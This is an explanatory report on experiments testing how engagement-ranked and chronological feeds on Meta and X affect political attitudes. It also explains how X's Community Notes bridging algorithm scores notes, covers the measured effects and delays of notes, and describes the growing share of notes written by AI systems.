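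Nearly everyone in these experiments had already used a ranked feed for years, so the researchers could measure the effect of removing some of its influence, but not the effect it had already had. The findings therefore do not show that feed algorithms have no effect on politics, although many people took them to mean that. Nyhan and colleagues warned that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarised people.

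### Switching the ranker on at X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested moving users in both directions between X's ranked "For you" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. They could do this because X let users choose their feed, and about a quarter of the participants already used the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants, all active US users of X, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

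This produced two experiments. Among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the other 3,759, they compared those who left the ranked feed with those who kept it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
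|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions together | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

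About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

If the ranker's effect were reversible, switching it off should have moved people about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The estimated shift was close to zero and, if anything, in the conservative direction. The group whose ranker was switched off was three times as large as the group that showed an effect, so a small sample does not explain the difference.

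Some participants let the extension record the posts each feed would show them. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. With ranking, posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news outlets fell from 27% to 11%. Entertainment posts gained the most, rising from 42% to 52%.

The researchers think the effect lasted because people changed whom they followed. At the end, 11.7% of people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks with the ranker, a user's chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have otherwise. People who switched the ranker off kept following the accounts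 it had presumably helped them find.

This is plausible, but it relies on less data than the main result. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so a gap of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to a new feed. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who bother to change the default may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure.

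### Why the results disagree

Lasting changes in whom people follow could explain why opinions stayed the same under Meta's chronological feed. They cannot explain why affective polarisation on X stayed the same even when people switched the ranker on. They also cannot explain Kalra's results from an Indian platform, where a survey found no difference in political attitudes between the random feed and the ranked one and was precise enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points. Users of that platform rarely follow one another, so old follows could not have preserved the ranker's influence.

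Differences between platforms probably matter more. In 2020, posts about politics made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. On X in 2023, they made up about half of both feeds. The two studies used different classifiers, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The chronological feed showed Facebook users more political content and X users less, so the two studies tested different treatments when they turned off the algorithm.

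The experiments may also have been too short to detect an effect on polarisation. Even if engagement ranking had caused all of the long-term growth in the American thermometer gap, three months of that growth would come to 0.15 degrees, or roughly 0.004 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could have detected. Opinions about a war or a court case can change faster. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that this is why the X experiment changed views on current issues but not party loyalty.

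However, short experiments can sometimes change affective polarisation. The remaining explanation is that a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for bridging. It sorts posts by time regardless of hostility, and in Milli's audit 38% of the political tweets in it still expressed animosity. Downranking like-minded sources on Facebook also barely reduced the hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of what they saw to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. When the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* moved hostile posts themselves up or down, feelings towards the other party did change.

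It would be wrong to read Meta's results, then, as evidence that no ranking can affect polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people left Facebook. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018. People who leave lose both the ranker and the accounts they follow, so a platform can evidently affect its users even where switching off its ranker does not. All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so none could show whether a ranker affects opinion by changing what people write.

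### Engagement or one company's tuning

The evidence that rankers add hostility comes from three companies that tune their systems differently. Twitter's ranked feed contained more out-group animosity than the chronological one, Facebook's contained more incivility, and the Indian platform's contained more toxic posts than a random selection. Engagement is the main thing the three rankers had in common, so it is a plausible cause. The increases were moderate, and on the Indian platform they depended heavily on the user's tastes.

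Only the X experiment found a shift towards conservative opinions. This may have happened because conservative posts attracted more engagement. Musk's ownership of X is another possible cause, but Gauthier and colleagues point to earlier research showing that Twitter's ranker already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. They also ran their experiment a year before he endorsed Trump.

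The contents of the feeds do not settle the question. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. A ranker that rewards engagement would be expected to produce this gap, but a post also collects more likes simply because the ranker shows it to millions of people. The collapse in posts by news outlets could have happened because few people reply to news or because X had chosen to penalise it. The ranker raised the shares of posts by liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points, yet participants started following only the conservative ones. Some of the effect therefore depended on who was writing and who was reading in the summer of 2023.

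Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one cannot isolate engagement as the cause, because the feeds differ in other ways. On X, the ranked feed also included posts from accounts users didn't follow. A cleaner test would draw on the same pool of posts and change only the weights on predicted engagement.

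## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

X has used bridging in Community Notes since 2022. It publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study this system much more closely than they can study a feed. The software has a narrower task than ranking a feed because it only has to decide whether to show each note. It bases that decision on people's ratings of the notes instead of on clicks.

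### From a draft to a published note

Volunteers called contributors write notes on posts they think are misleading, either to correct them or to add missing context. Contributors need at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes, and X lets them write their own only after enough of their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts on those notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates this requirement to September 2022.

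Software also writes some of the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Human contributors rate these notes the same way as any others.

Each rater marks a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons, such as "incorrect". The system was originally called Birdwatch. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) observed that most people rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally. People who followed a post's author were therefore much more likely to rate the notes on it, so a simple vote count would partly measure who follows whom.

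Every note begins with the status "Needs More Ratings". As ratings arrive, the software recalculates the note's score and can change the status to "Helpful", which puts the note under the post for everyone to see, or to "Not Helpful". Most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that X had displayed 10% of 437,396 notes from between late 2022 and mid-2024.

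### The model behind the score

The score comes from matrix factorisation, a method that explains a table of ratings by a few numbers per rater and per item. Here the table has a row for each rater and a column for each note, and nearly all of it is empty. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

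The first term, μ, is the same for everybody and measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures how lenient one rater is. If a rater's intercept is 0.2 and μ is 0.3, the model predicts a rating of 0.5 from her before taking the note into account, so her "helpful" is weaker evidence than one from a stricter rater.

The viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a single line with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating; if they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. The note intercept measures the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and Community Notes uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

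The software works out raters' positions from their ratings, without a list of who is on the left or the right. It starts with arbitrary positions and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. Raters who have judged the same notes alike end up near each other, and which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary.

Community Notes estimates how much of a note's support comes from shared viewpoint and leaves that part out. An ordinary recommender uses the same mathematics for nearly the opposite purpose, to find items close to the user's own position because the user will probably like them.

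### Two notes and two rules

Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater intercept is zero, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. Two notes each receive twenty ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at +1 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −1 | 0 of 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
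| Majority rule (at least 84% approval) | Shown | Not shown |
| Bridging rule (intercept of at least 0.40) | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for raters at +1 and 0 for raters at −1. An intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5 give exactly these values, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For note B, the model has to predict 0.9 and 0.7, which an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.1 produce. These figures leave out the penalties X adds to the calculation, but with this many ratings from both sides, these would barely change the results.

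In this simplified setting, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3. The number of people on each side does not affect the intercept, so another thousand supporters at +1 would not help note A. A note reaches 0.40 when the two rates average 70%.

The approval rates on the two sides do not both have to be high. A note that everyone at +1 but only 45% of those at −1 rate helpful gets an intercept of 0.425 and passes, although most of one side rejected it. X's help pages describe the rule as requiring "enough contributors from different points of view" to rate a note helpful. That is a fair summary, but the model is looser than a strict form of diverse approval that uses the lower of the two rates.

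Until 28 February 2022, the platform used the majority rule in the table. A note became "Helpful" if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and "Not Helpful" if at most 29% were. The rule's weakness was that a large enough group of like-minded people could publish a note by themselves.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors became less neatly divided into two opposing camps, going from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect split. But the share of negative relationships between raters and note authors rose from 32% to 39%.

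X had told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so they may have adapted to it. But the comparison has no control group, and the number of people rating notes doubled in the meantime. Polarisation also declined among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers are a less likely explanation, but other changes on the platform or in the news could still account for the decline.

The same researchers asked outsiders to judge 160 notes. Notes from the later period did better on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had also drawn the notes at random from everything contributors wrote, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the bridging rule picks better notes than the majority rule.

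### Why intercepts carry the larger penalty

The software minimises the sum of its squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of every intercept and 0.03 times the square of every factor. The penalty for an intercept is therefore five times that for an equally large factor, so the model uses viewpoint to explain a rating whenever possible.

The unequal penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters at +1 all find a note helpful and nobody at −1 has rated it. The intercept and factor must together account for the 0.7 gap between μ and the observed ratings. The ratings can't show whether the note is excellent or merely suits people at +1, so the penalties determine how the gap is divided. With X's values, the intercept is about 0.12 and the factor about 0.58. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.35, and one side's support alone would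 bring the note close to publication.

As ratings come in from the other side, the estimates depend more on the ratings and less on the penalties. Applying the penalties to note B lowers its intercept only from 0.5 to about 0.496. The penalties also pull all estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, which makes it harder for a handful of early votes to publish a note.

### Further conditions for publication

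The full system fits the model several times and checks much more than the intercept. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper based on a rebuilt version of X's ranking software, describes the steps. The software first drops raters who have made fewer than ten ratings and notes that have received fewer than five. After a first fit, it calculates how helpful each contributor has been, removes those with low scores, and fits the model again without them.

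Bad notes lower an author's standing far more than good notes raise it. One measure in X's *contributor scores* is the share of an author's notes that became "Helpful" minus five times the share that became "Not Helpful". An author with 20% "Helpful" notes and 4% "Not Helpful" notes scores zero on this measure.

A note must then pass the 0.40 threshold and several further tests:

- Its viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A, at exactly 0.5, would fail this test as well.
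- It needs a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings.
- Raters must broadly agree on why the note is helpful. If the software cannot assign two explanations, such as "addresses the claim", the note goes back to "Needs More Ratings".
- The bar rises if "incorrect" is a surprisingly common complaint. X (2025) applies this test to raters who, on the model's predictions, were unlikely to make that complaint.

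The limit on the viewpoint factor has no effect in the simplified example, because any note with an intercept of 0.40 has a factor of at most 0.3. The limit matters when raters are nearer the middle. With raters at +0.5 and −0.5, approval rates of 100% and 40% would still give an intercept of 0.40, but the factor would be 0.6 and the note would fail.

The software marks a note "Not Helpful" if its intercept is below −0.05 minus 0.8 times the size of its factor. This threshold is −0.05 for a note with a factor of zero and −0.45 for one with note A's factor. Divisive notes therefore tend to remain in "Needs More Ratings", where ordinary users never see them. The software also adds made-up ratings to a note, refits the model to estimate how far the intercept could plausibly move, and marks the note "Not Helpful" if even the upper estimate is below −0.04.

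X also runs versions of the model for particular topics and for groups of contributors, and combines their results into one status. A note on a recognised topic may have to wait until the topic model has enough ratings.

A note that passes every test can still disappear later. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed went on to lose their "Helpful" status and were no longer shown. Displaying a note brings a surge of new ratings, and the raters were more divided than those who had approved it. Raters whose past votes resembled the author's became more supportive, while those who had usually voted differently became more negative.

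X tries to prevent such reversals by keeping every qualifying note hidden for at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. It can extend the wait by up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. The model's inputs include whether ratings arrived in a burst and how raters treated other notes on the same post. X tuned the model to hold back no more than 60% of the notes that would have kept their status anyway. That is a high limit, since a misleading post can spread widely in three hours. The 30.2% figure comes from data ending in July 2024, and X refined this model in March 2025, so the share may have changed.

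Once a note is two weeks old, the software stabilises its status.

### Who writes notes and which ones pass

The most detailed account of which notes are shown is *Two Fault Lines* by Andreou and Sirivianos (2026). They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, using data X released on 14 June 2026. X had published 10.85% of these notes.

A note's chance of being published depends heavily on its subject. X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, compared with 9.0% on COVID and vaccines, 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. Nearly everyone agrees that a fake cryptocurrency giveaway is fake, but on the contested topics people disagree about what counts as misleading. The researchers sorted notes by English keywords, which matched only a fifth of them, so these rates describe mainly English-language notes.

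About 71% of notes fell on the same side of the political line as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among contributors with a strong viewpoint, 9.4% wrote notes that stayed near the middle. The busiest 1% of raters supplied 23% of the ratings and the busiest 10% supplied 62%, so a fairly small group has a large influence on where the model places that line.

### Whether one line is enough

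The model places each rater on a single line, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right. But two people who vote for the same party can still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency or a national newspaper. If they both find a note helpful, it has arguably bridged a real divide, even though the model places them at the same point on the line.

According to X's documentation, the model uses one axis "to avoid overfitting", that is, to avoid fitting quirks in the existing ratings that will not recur in new ones. This precaution was sensible when Wojcik and colleagues developed the model, because they had only about 160,000 ratings from 7,544 people. X expected to add axes as the data grew.

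Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the data now support more than one axis. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and measured its error in predicting the hidden ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it. When they shuffled the ratings at random, adding a second axis did not reduce the error.

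An extra axis could still reflect what notes are about instead of what raters believe. To check, the researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on the two topics. The second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did (0.049 and 0.031). Someone's ratings of notes on other subjects evidently help predict how she will rate a note on vaccines, even after accounting for her position on the main axis.

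Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis. Notes on immigration divide left from right more than any others, but they lie near the middle of the second axis. The researchers interpret this axis as trust in institutions. Active raters form two separate clusters on the political axis, while people are spread continuously along the second.

Notes that divide raters along this axis are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least by politics, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and grouped them by distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the closest group and 11.7% of the furthest. The pattern also held with lower minimums or none, so a lack of ratings on some notes doesn't fully explain it.

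Most of these notes would remain unpublished under the present rule even if a second axis were added. In the study, their intercepts were about equally low whether the researchers fitted one axis or two.

A variation on the earlier example shows why. Suppose half the people on each political side trust institutions and the other half are sceptics. Everyone who trusts institutions finds a vaccine note helpful, as do 30% of the sceptics, so 65% of each side approves. A model with one political axis gives the note an intercept of 0.35 and a factor of zero, as if it were a slightly weak note that divided nobody. A model with two axes gives it the same intercept, plus a factor of 0.35 on the second axis, which records the split between people who trust institutions and sceptics. The note isn't published under either model, but only the second model shows who supports it.

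The models can give different results when the groups are unequal. If four-fifths of the raters on each political side trust institutions, overall approval rises to 86%. The note's one-axis intercept is then 0.56, high enough for it to appear, but its two-axis intercept stays at 0.35, which is too low. If most raters are sceptics, the two-axis model could show a note that the one-axis model rejects. Adding an axis would therefore change which notes X publishes, but whether X would publish more depends on who the raters are.

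X would also have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be looser. Under the looser rule, a note could appear because left and right agreed on it, even if nearly everyone who distrusts health agencies thought it was wrong. Andreou and Sirivianos leave this choice open. They also did not check whether the unpublished notes were accurate, and some may have been poor.

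There is strong evidence that a second axis exists, but weaker evidence about what it measures. Nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions, so the label is inferred from where topics fall on the axis. The second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test was only weakly correlated with the one in the main analysis (0.26), so the two may be different axes. The second axis could also partly reflect region or language. Differences in raters' leniency and a curved relationship with the political axis could contribute too, although together they account for under a tenth of the variation among active raters.

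The researchers refitted only the basic model that X's various versions share. No one can now repeat the work at the same scale from public data, because X keeps only its latest release online and the July 2026 release yielded just 55.7 million usable ratings. The three-axis comparison comes from that smaller release. The researchers had found a similar gain from a second axis in the June data before X replaced them.

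### Small languages

A note in a small language can fail simply because too few people rate it. Andreou and Sirivianos grouped notes by script and accented letters, then calculated how many in each group would have been published if they had received ratings in the same pattern as notes worldwide.

| Group | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
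| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

Notes are not at a disadvantage simply because they are written in a language other than English. Before any adjustment, only Hindi and Greek notes fell below the worldwide rate, and after adjustment only Hindi notes did. The researchers conclude that Greek notes lack ratings and that the bridging rule is not biased against them.

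The adjustment is less reliable than it looks in the table. People see and rate a note more once X has published it, so a high number of ratings is partly a result of publication. X published a smaller share of Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings than of notes worldwide with similar numbers. The adjusted Greek rate catches up mainly because of 254 notes with 100 to 499 ratings, of which X published 31%, compared with 18% worldwide. Greek notes also tend to divide raters more than average on the second axis, so the shortage of raters may not be the only obstacle to publication.

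Community Notes clearly has too few raters in small languages such as Greek. Greek notes make up 0.08% of the total, and half of them have fewer than 20 ratings. X's models for particular groups of contributors had not decided the status of any of the 149 Greek notes X published. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in such languages and suggest that machine translation could let others help. They advise against lowering the threshold for small languages, where an organised group would need the fewest accounts to take over the ratings.

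## What Community Notes has changed in practice

People share a post much less once a note appears under it. Notes reduce the overall sharing of misleading posts far less, because most proposed notes never appear and the rest usually appear after most of the sharing is over. The system has changed since researchers measured these effects. By June 2026, software run by X was writing about half of the notes that X displayed.

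### Twitter's first tests

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter reported the first tests in 2022. In one, the company randomly chose which users would see notes during normal use of the site. Users who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it.

In the team's survey experiments, notes chosen by the bridging rule made people about 26% less likely to agree with the main claim of a misleading tweet, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes barely changed people's ratings of the tweet's accuracy. The researchers suspect that some people accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

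An earlier round of the survey compared bridging with the majority rule it replaced. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by majority rule. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful. The later figure of 26% suggests 41% was somewhat high, so the real advantage of bridging is probably smaller than in this comparison.

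### What a note does to a post

Randomly choosing which users see a note cannot measure its effect on a post's total spread, because a user who decides not to repost also keeps the post from followers who might have reposted it. Two independent teams have therefore tracked the overall spread of posts, comparing those that displayed a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, recording views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. For each of the 6,757 posts that received a note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts without notes whose counts had followed the same course until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the two afterwards.

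*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) used 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The study paired each post that displayed a note with a similar one that did not, and compared how reposts changed in the two groups. For example, if reposts of the noted posts fell from 100 an hour to 20 while reposts of their partners fell from 100 to 50, the method would estimate that the noted posts would have fallen to 50 without the notes, and that the notes therefore reduced reposts by 60%.

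| Estimated effect of a note | After the note appeared | In total, including sharing before the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts (Chuai and colleagues) | −61.2% | −14.9% |
| Reposts (Slaughter and colleagues) | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes (Slaughter and colleagues) | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies (Slaughter and colleagues) | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views (Slaughter and colleagues) | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two estimates for reposts are closer when compared over the months that both studies cover, for which Chuai and colleagues found reductions of 46–55%. Their overall figure is higher because the effect grew over time, perhaps partly because notes began to appear faster.

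The 14.9% is an average across posts, and widely shared posts lost more than that. Posts received an average of 1,792 reposts in their first 36 hours, 19% fewer than the predicted 2,222.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) called it curious that Chuai and colleagues had reported a reduction of about 61% in one study and no effect on engagement in another. They explain that the study that found no effect compared total engagement before and shortly after the launch, when notes prevented fewer reposts.

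Neither team could assign notes at random, so notes that won broad agreement may have tended to appear on more obviously false posts, which people might have lost interest in anyway. Both teams checked for this. Reposts in the paired groups had followed nearly the same path before the notes appeared, and Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they limited the comparison posts to those whose unpublished notes had scored well. Two different methods also gave similar answers. Together, this is strong evidence that notes reduce sharing, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

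Notes reduced views much less than reposts, and many people still see a post after it gets a note. Chuai and colleagues point out that X's ranking code does not penalise posts for having notes, so the feed can keep recommending them.

Users on the left and right cut their sharing by almost the same amount (62.5% and 62.6%). Familiarity with the author mattered more. People who had never interacted with the author reposted 68% less, compared with 59% less for those who had. Notes were also less effective on posts from accounts with many followers and on posts about politics or health.

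Some authors delete their posts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it, because these notes are similar except that X displays only those above the threshold. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts with notes just above the threshold. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, displaying a note would raise the share to about 18%.

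There is less evidence that a note changes an author's later behaviour. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant change in how much corrected authors posted or in the share that was misleading. They also don't seem to lose followers, as the title of *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) indicates.

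Displaying a note also makes the replies to a post angrier. An earlier study reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, with larger effects on political posts. The anger may be aimed at the author for misleading people, which some would welcome. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a text chosen for its appeal to both sides will calm the discussion around it.

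### Missing, late and withdrawn notes

Between January 2021 and January 2025, contributors proposed notes on just over a million posts. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a note ever appeared on only 13.55% of those posts. In August 2023, Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with an allegation of election interference. Contributors proposed 90 notes on the post, and X displayed none of them.

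A low rate is not always a failure, because some contributors write notes to argue that a post needs no note, and some posts are jokes or opinions. Nobody knows what share of misleading posts on X gets a note, because there is no reliable way to find them all.

A shortage of ratings only partly explains why some notes have no verdict. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being published. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten. The other 46% had enough ratings but still had no verdict, so recruiting more raters might not help them.

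Notes also arrive late. Chuai and colleagues found that the median note appeared 18.1 hours after its post. A post that received a note had typically collected half of the reposts it would get in its first 36 hours after only 6.25 hours, and just 13.5% of notes appeared before that halfway point. The researchers estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% instead of 14.9%. Notes added after 24 hours made no detectable difference to the total.

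Slaughter and colleagues found the same pattern. Notes cut total reposts by 24.9% in the quarter of posts that received them fastest, within 12 hours, but by 0.1% in the slowest quarter, where they took more than 47 hours. The late notes seem to have revived interest in old posts. After they appeared, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27% more, although likes and reposts still grew less than expected.

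Almost a third of displayed notes later disappear. Some posts keep another note, but in Chuai and colleagues' study of note stability, about 28% of posts that had displayed a note ended up with none. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential users. Notes also do the least to reduce sharing on these posts.

Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning ones. The data are not enough to determine whether this difference is due to the notes, the posts or the people rating the notes.

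### How contributors behave

After Community Notes switched from majority rule to bridging in 2022, contributors criticised one another more, but their criticism was less divided along the line between the two camps. Bertani and colleagues found that the divide was also less sharp in the positions that the scoring model assigns to raters and notes. After X's usual filters, their data contained 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, counting anyone active in both periods twice.

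Before the switch, the positions formed two clear clusters, one on each side. Afterwards, the clusters gradually became less distinct. This could reflect people slowly adapting to a new incentive or a slow change in who took part. The shift was smaller among people active in both periods, which suggests that newcomers account for some of it.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra criticism may come from how newcomers earn the right to write notes, though they did not test this explanation. Newcomers qualify by rating other people's notes in line with the eventual verdicts. To rate a note "not helpful", they need to find only one obvious flaw, whereas an honest "helpful" rating requires checking that the sources support the claim, so newcomers who want to qualify quickly have a reason to look for bad notes.

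The paper's discussion also associates the switch with "higher note helpfulness", but its test of quality doesn't support a claim that strong. A difference as large as the one it found would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

Another concern is whether enough people will keep writing notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The top 1% of note writers have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

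It is unclear whether the low publication rate drives contributors away. The researchers tested this by comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the margin of error runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the effect could be large or absent. When a fault in May 2025 briefly hid all notes from X, the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some people evidently care whether notes are visible, though many kept contributing when they weren't.

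### AI note writers

In September 2025, X began to let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. Raters see a label identifying these notes as AI-generated.

AI accounts must pass a test before they can publish notes for rating. X checks 50 trial notes for working links, abusive language and signs of opinion. After that, an account's daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its recent notes that became "Helpful" minus the share that became "Not Helpful". A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

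By far the largest participant is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe how it works:

- It receives lists of posts that users have asked for notes on, or have queried by asking X's chatbot whether they are true.
- A model predicts which of these posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the system drops most of the rest.
- Two versions of Grok, X's language model, search the web and draft notes. One has extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
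- Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or whose sources do not support them.
- Once a note has three ratings, the system checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. The AI share of published notes had grown very fast. The R Street Institute's figures imply that AI accounts wrote about 14% of published notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Indicator, which follows this share in its *AI Community Notes tracker*, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of published notes in the first three weeks of May.

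X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Miller and colleagues are mostly right to describe AI writing as an addition to human work, and they point out that 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal. But their figures also suggest that human output has fallen. If the Community Writer's share in September was still 52%, everyone else together published about 11% fewer notes than human contributors alone had a year before. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also find that human contributions are far below their peak. The decline began before AI writers arrived, so AI writers can't be the only cause.

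Only AI had proposed notes on another 42% of posts with a published note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those people may just as well have given up because AI had already proposed one.

Comparisons of AI and human notes depend heavily on which human notes are included. The R Street Institute found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones succeeded. However, AI accounts work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

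*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using AI and human notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker's own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. That human rate is about twice the rate for human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street's figures came from the choice of posts.

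The AI notes in this test were at a disadvantage because X made posts available to the software only after enough users had flagged them. Two-thirds of the human notes therefore came first, and the typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note. People on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, although the difference was smallest on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters most often praised the AI notes for their neutral language and sources. They therefore seem to find AI notes at least as good as human ones, but their ratings don't establish that the AI notes are more accurate.

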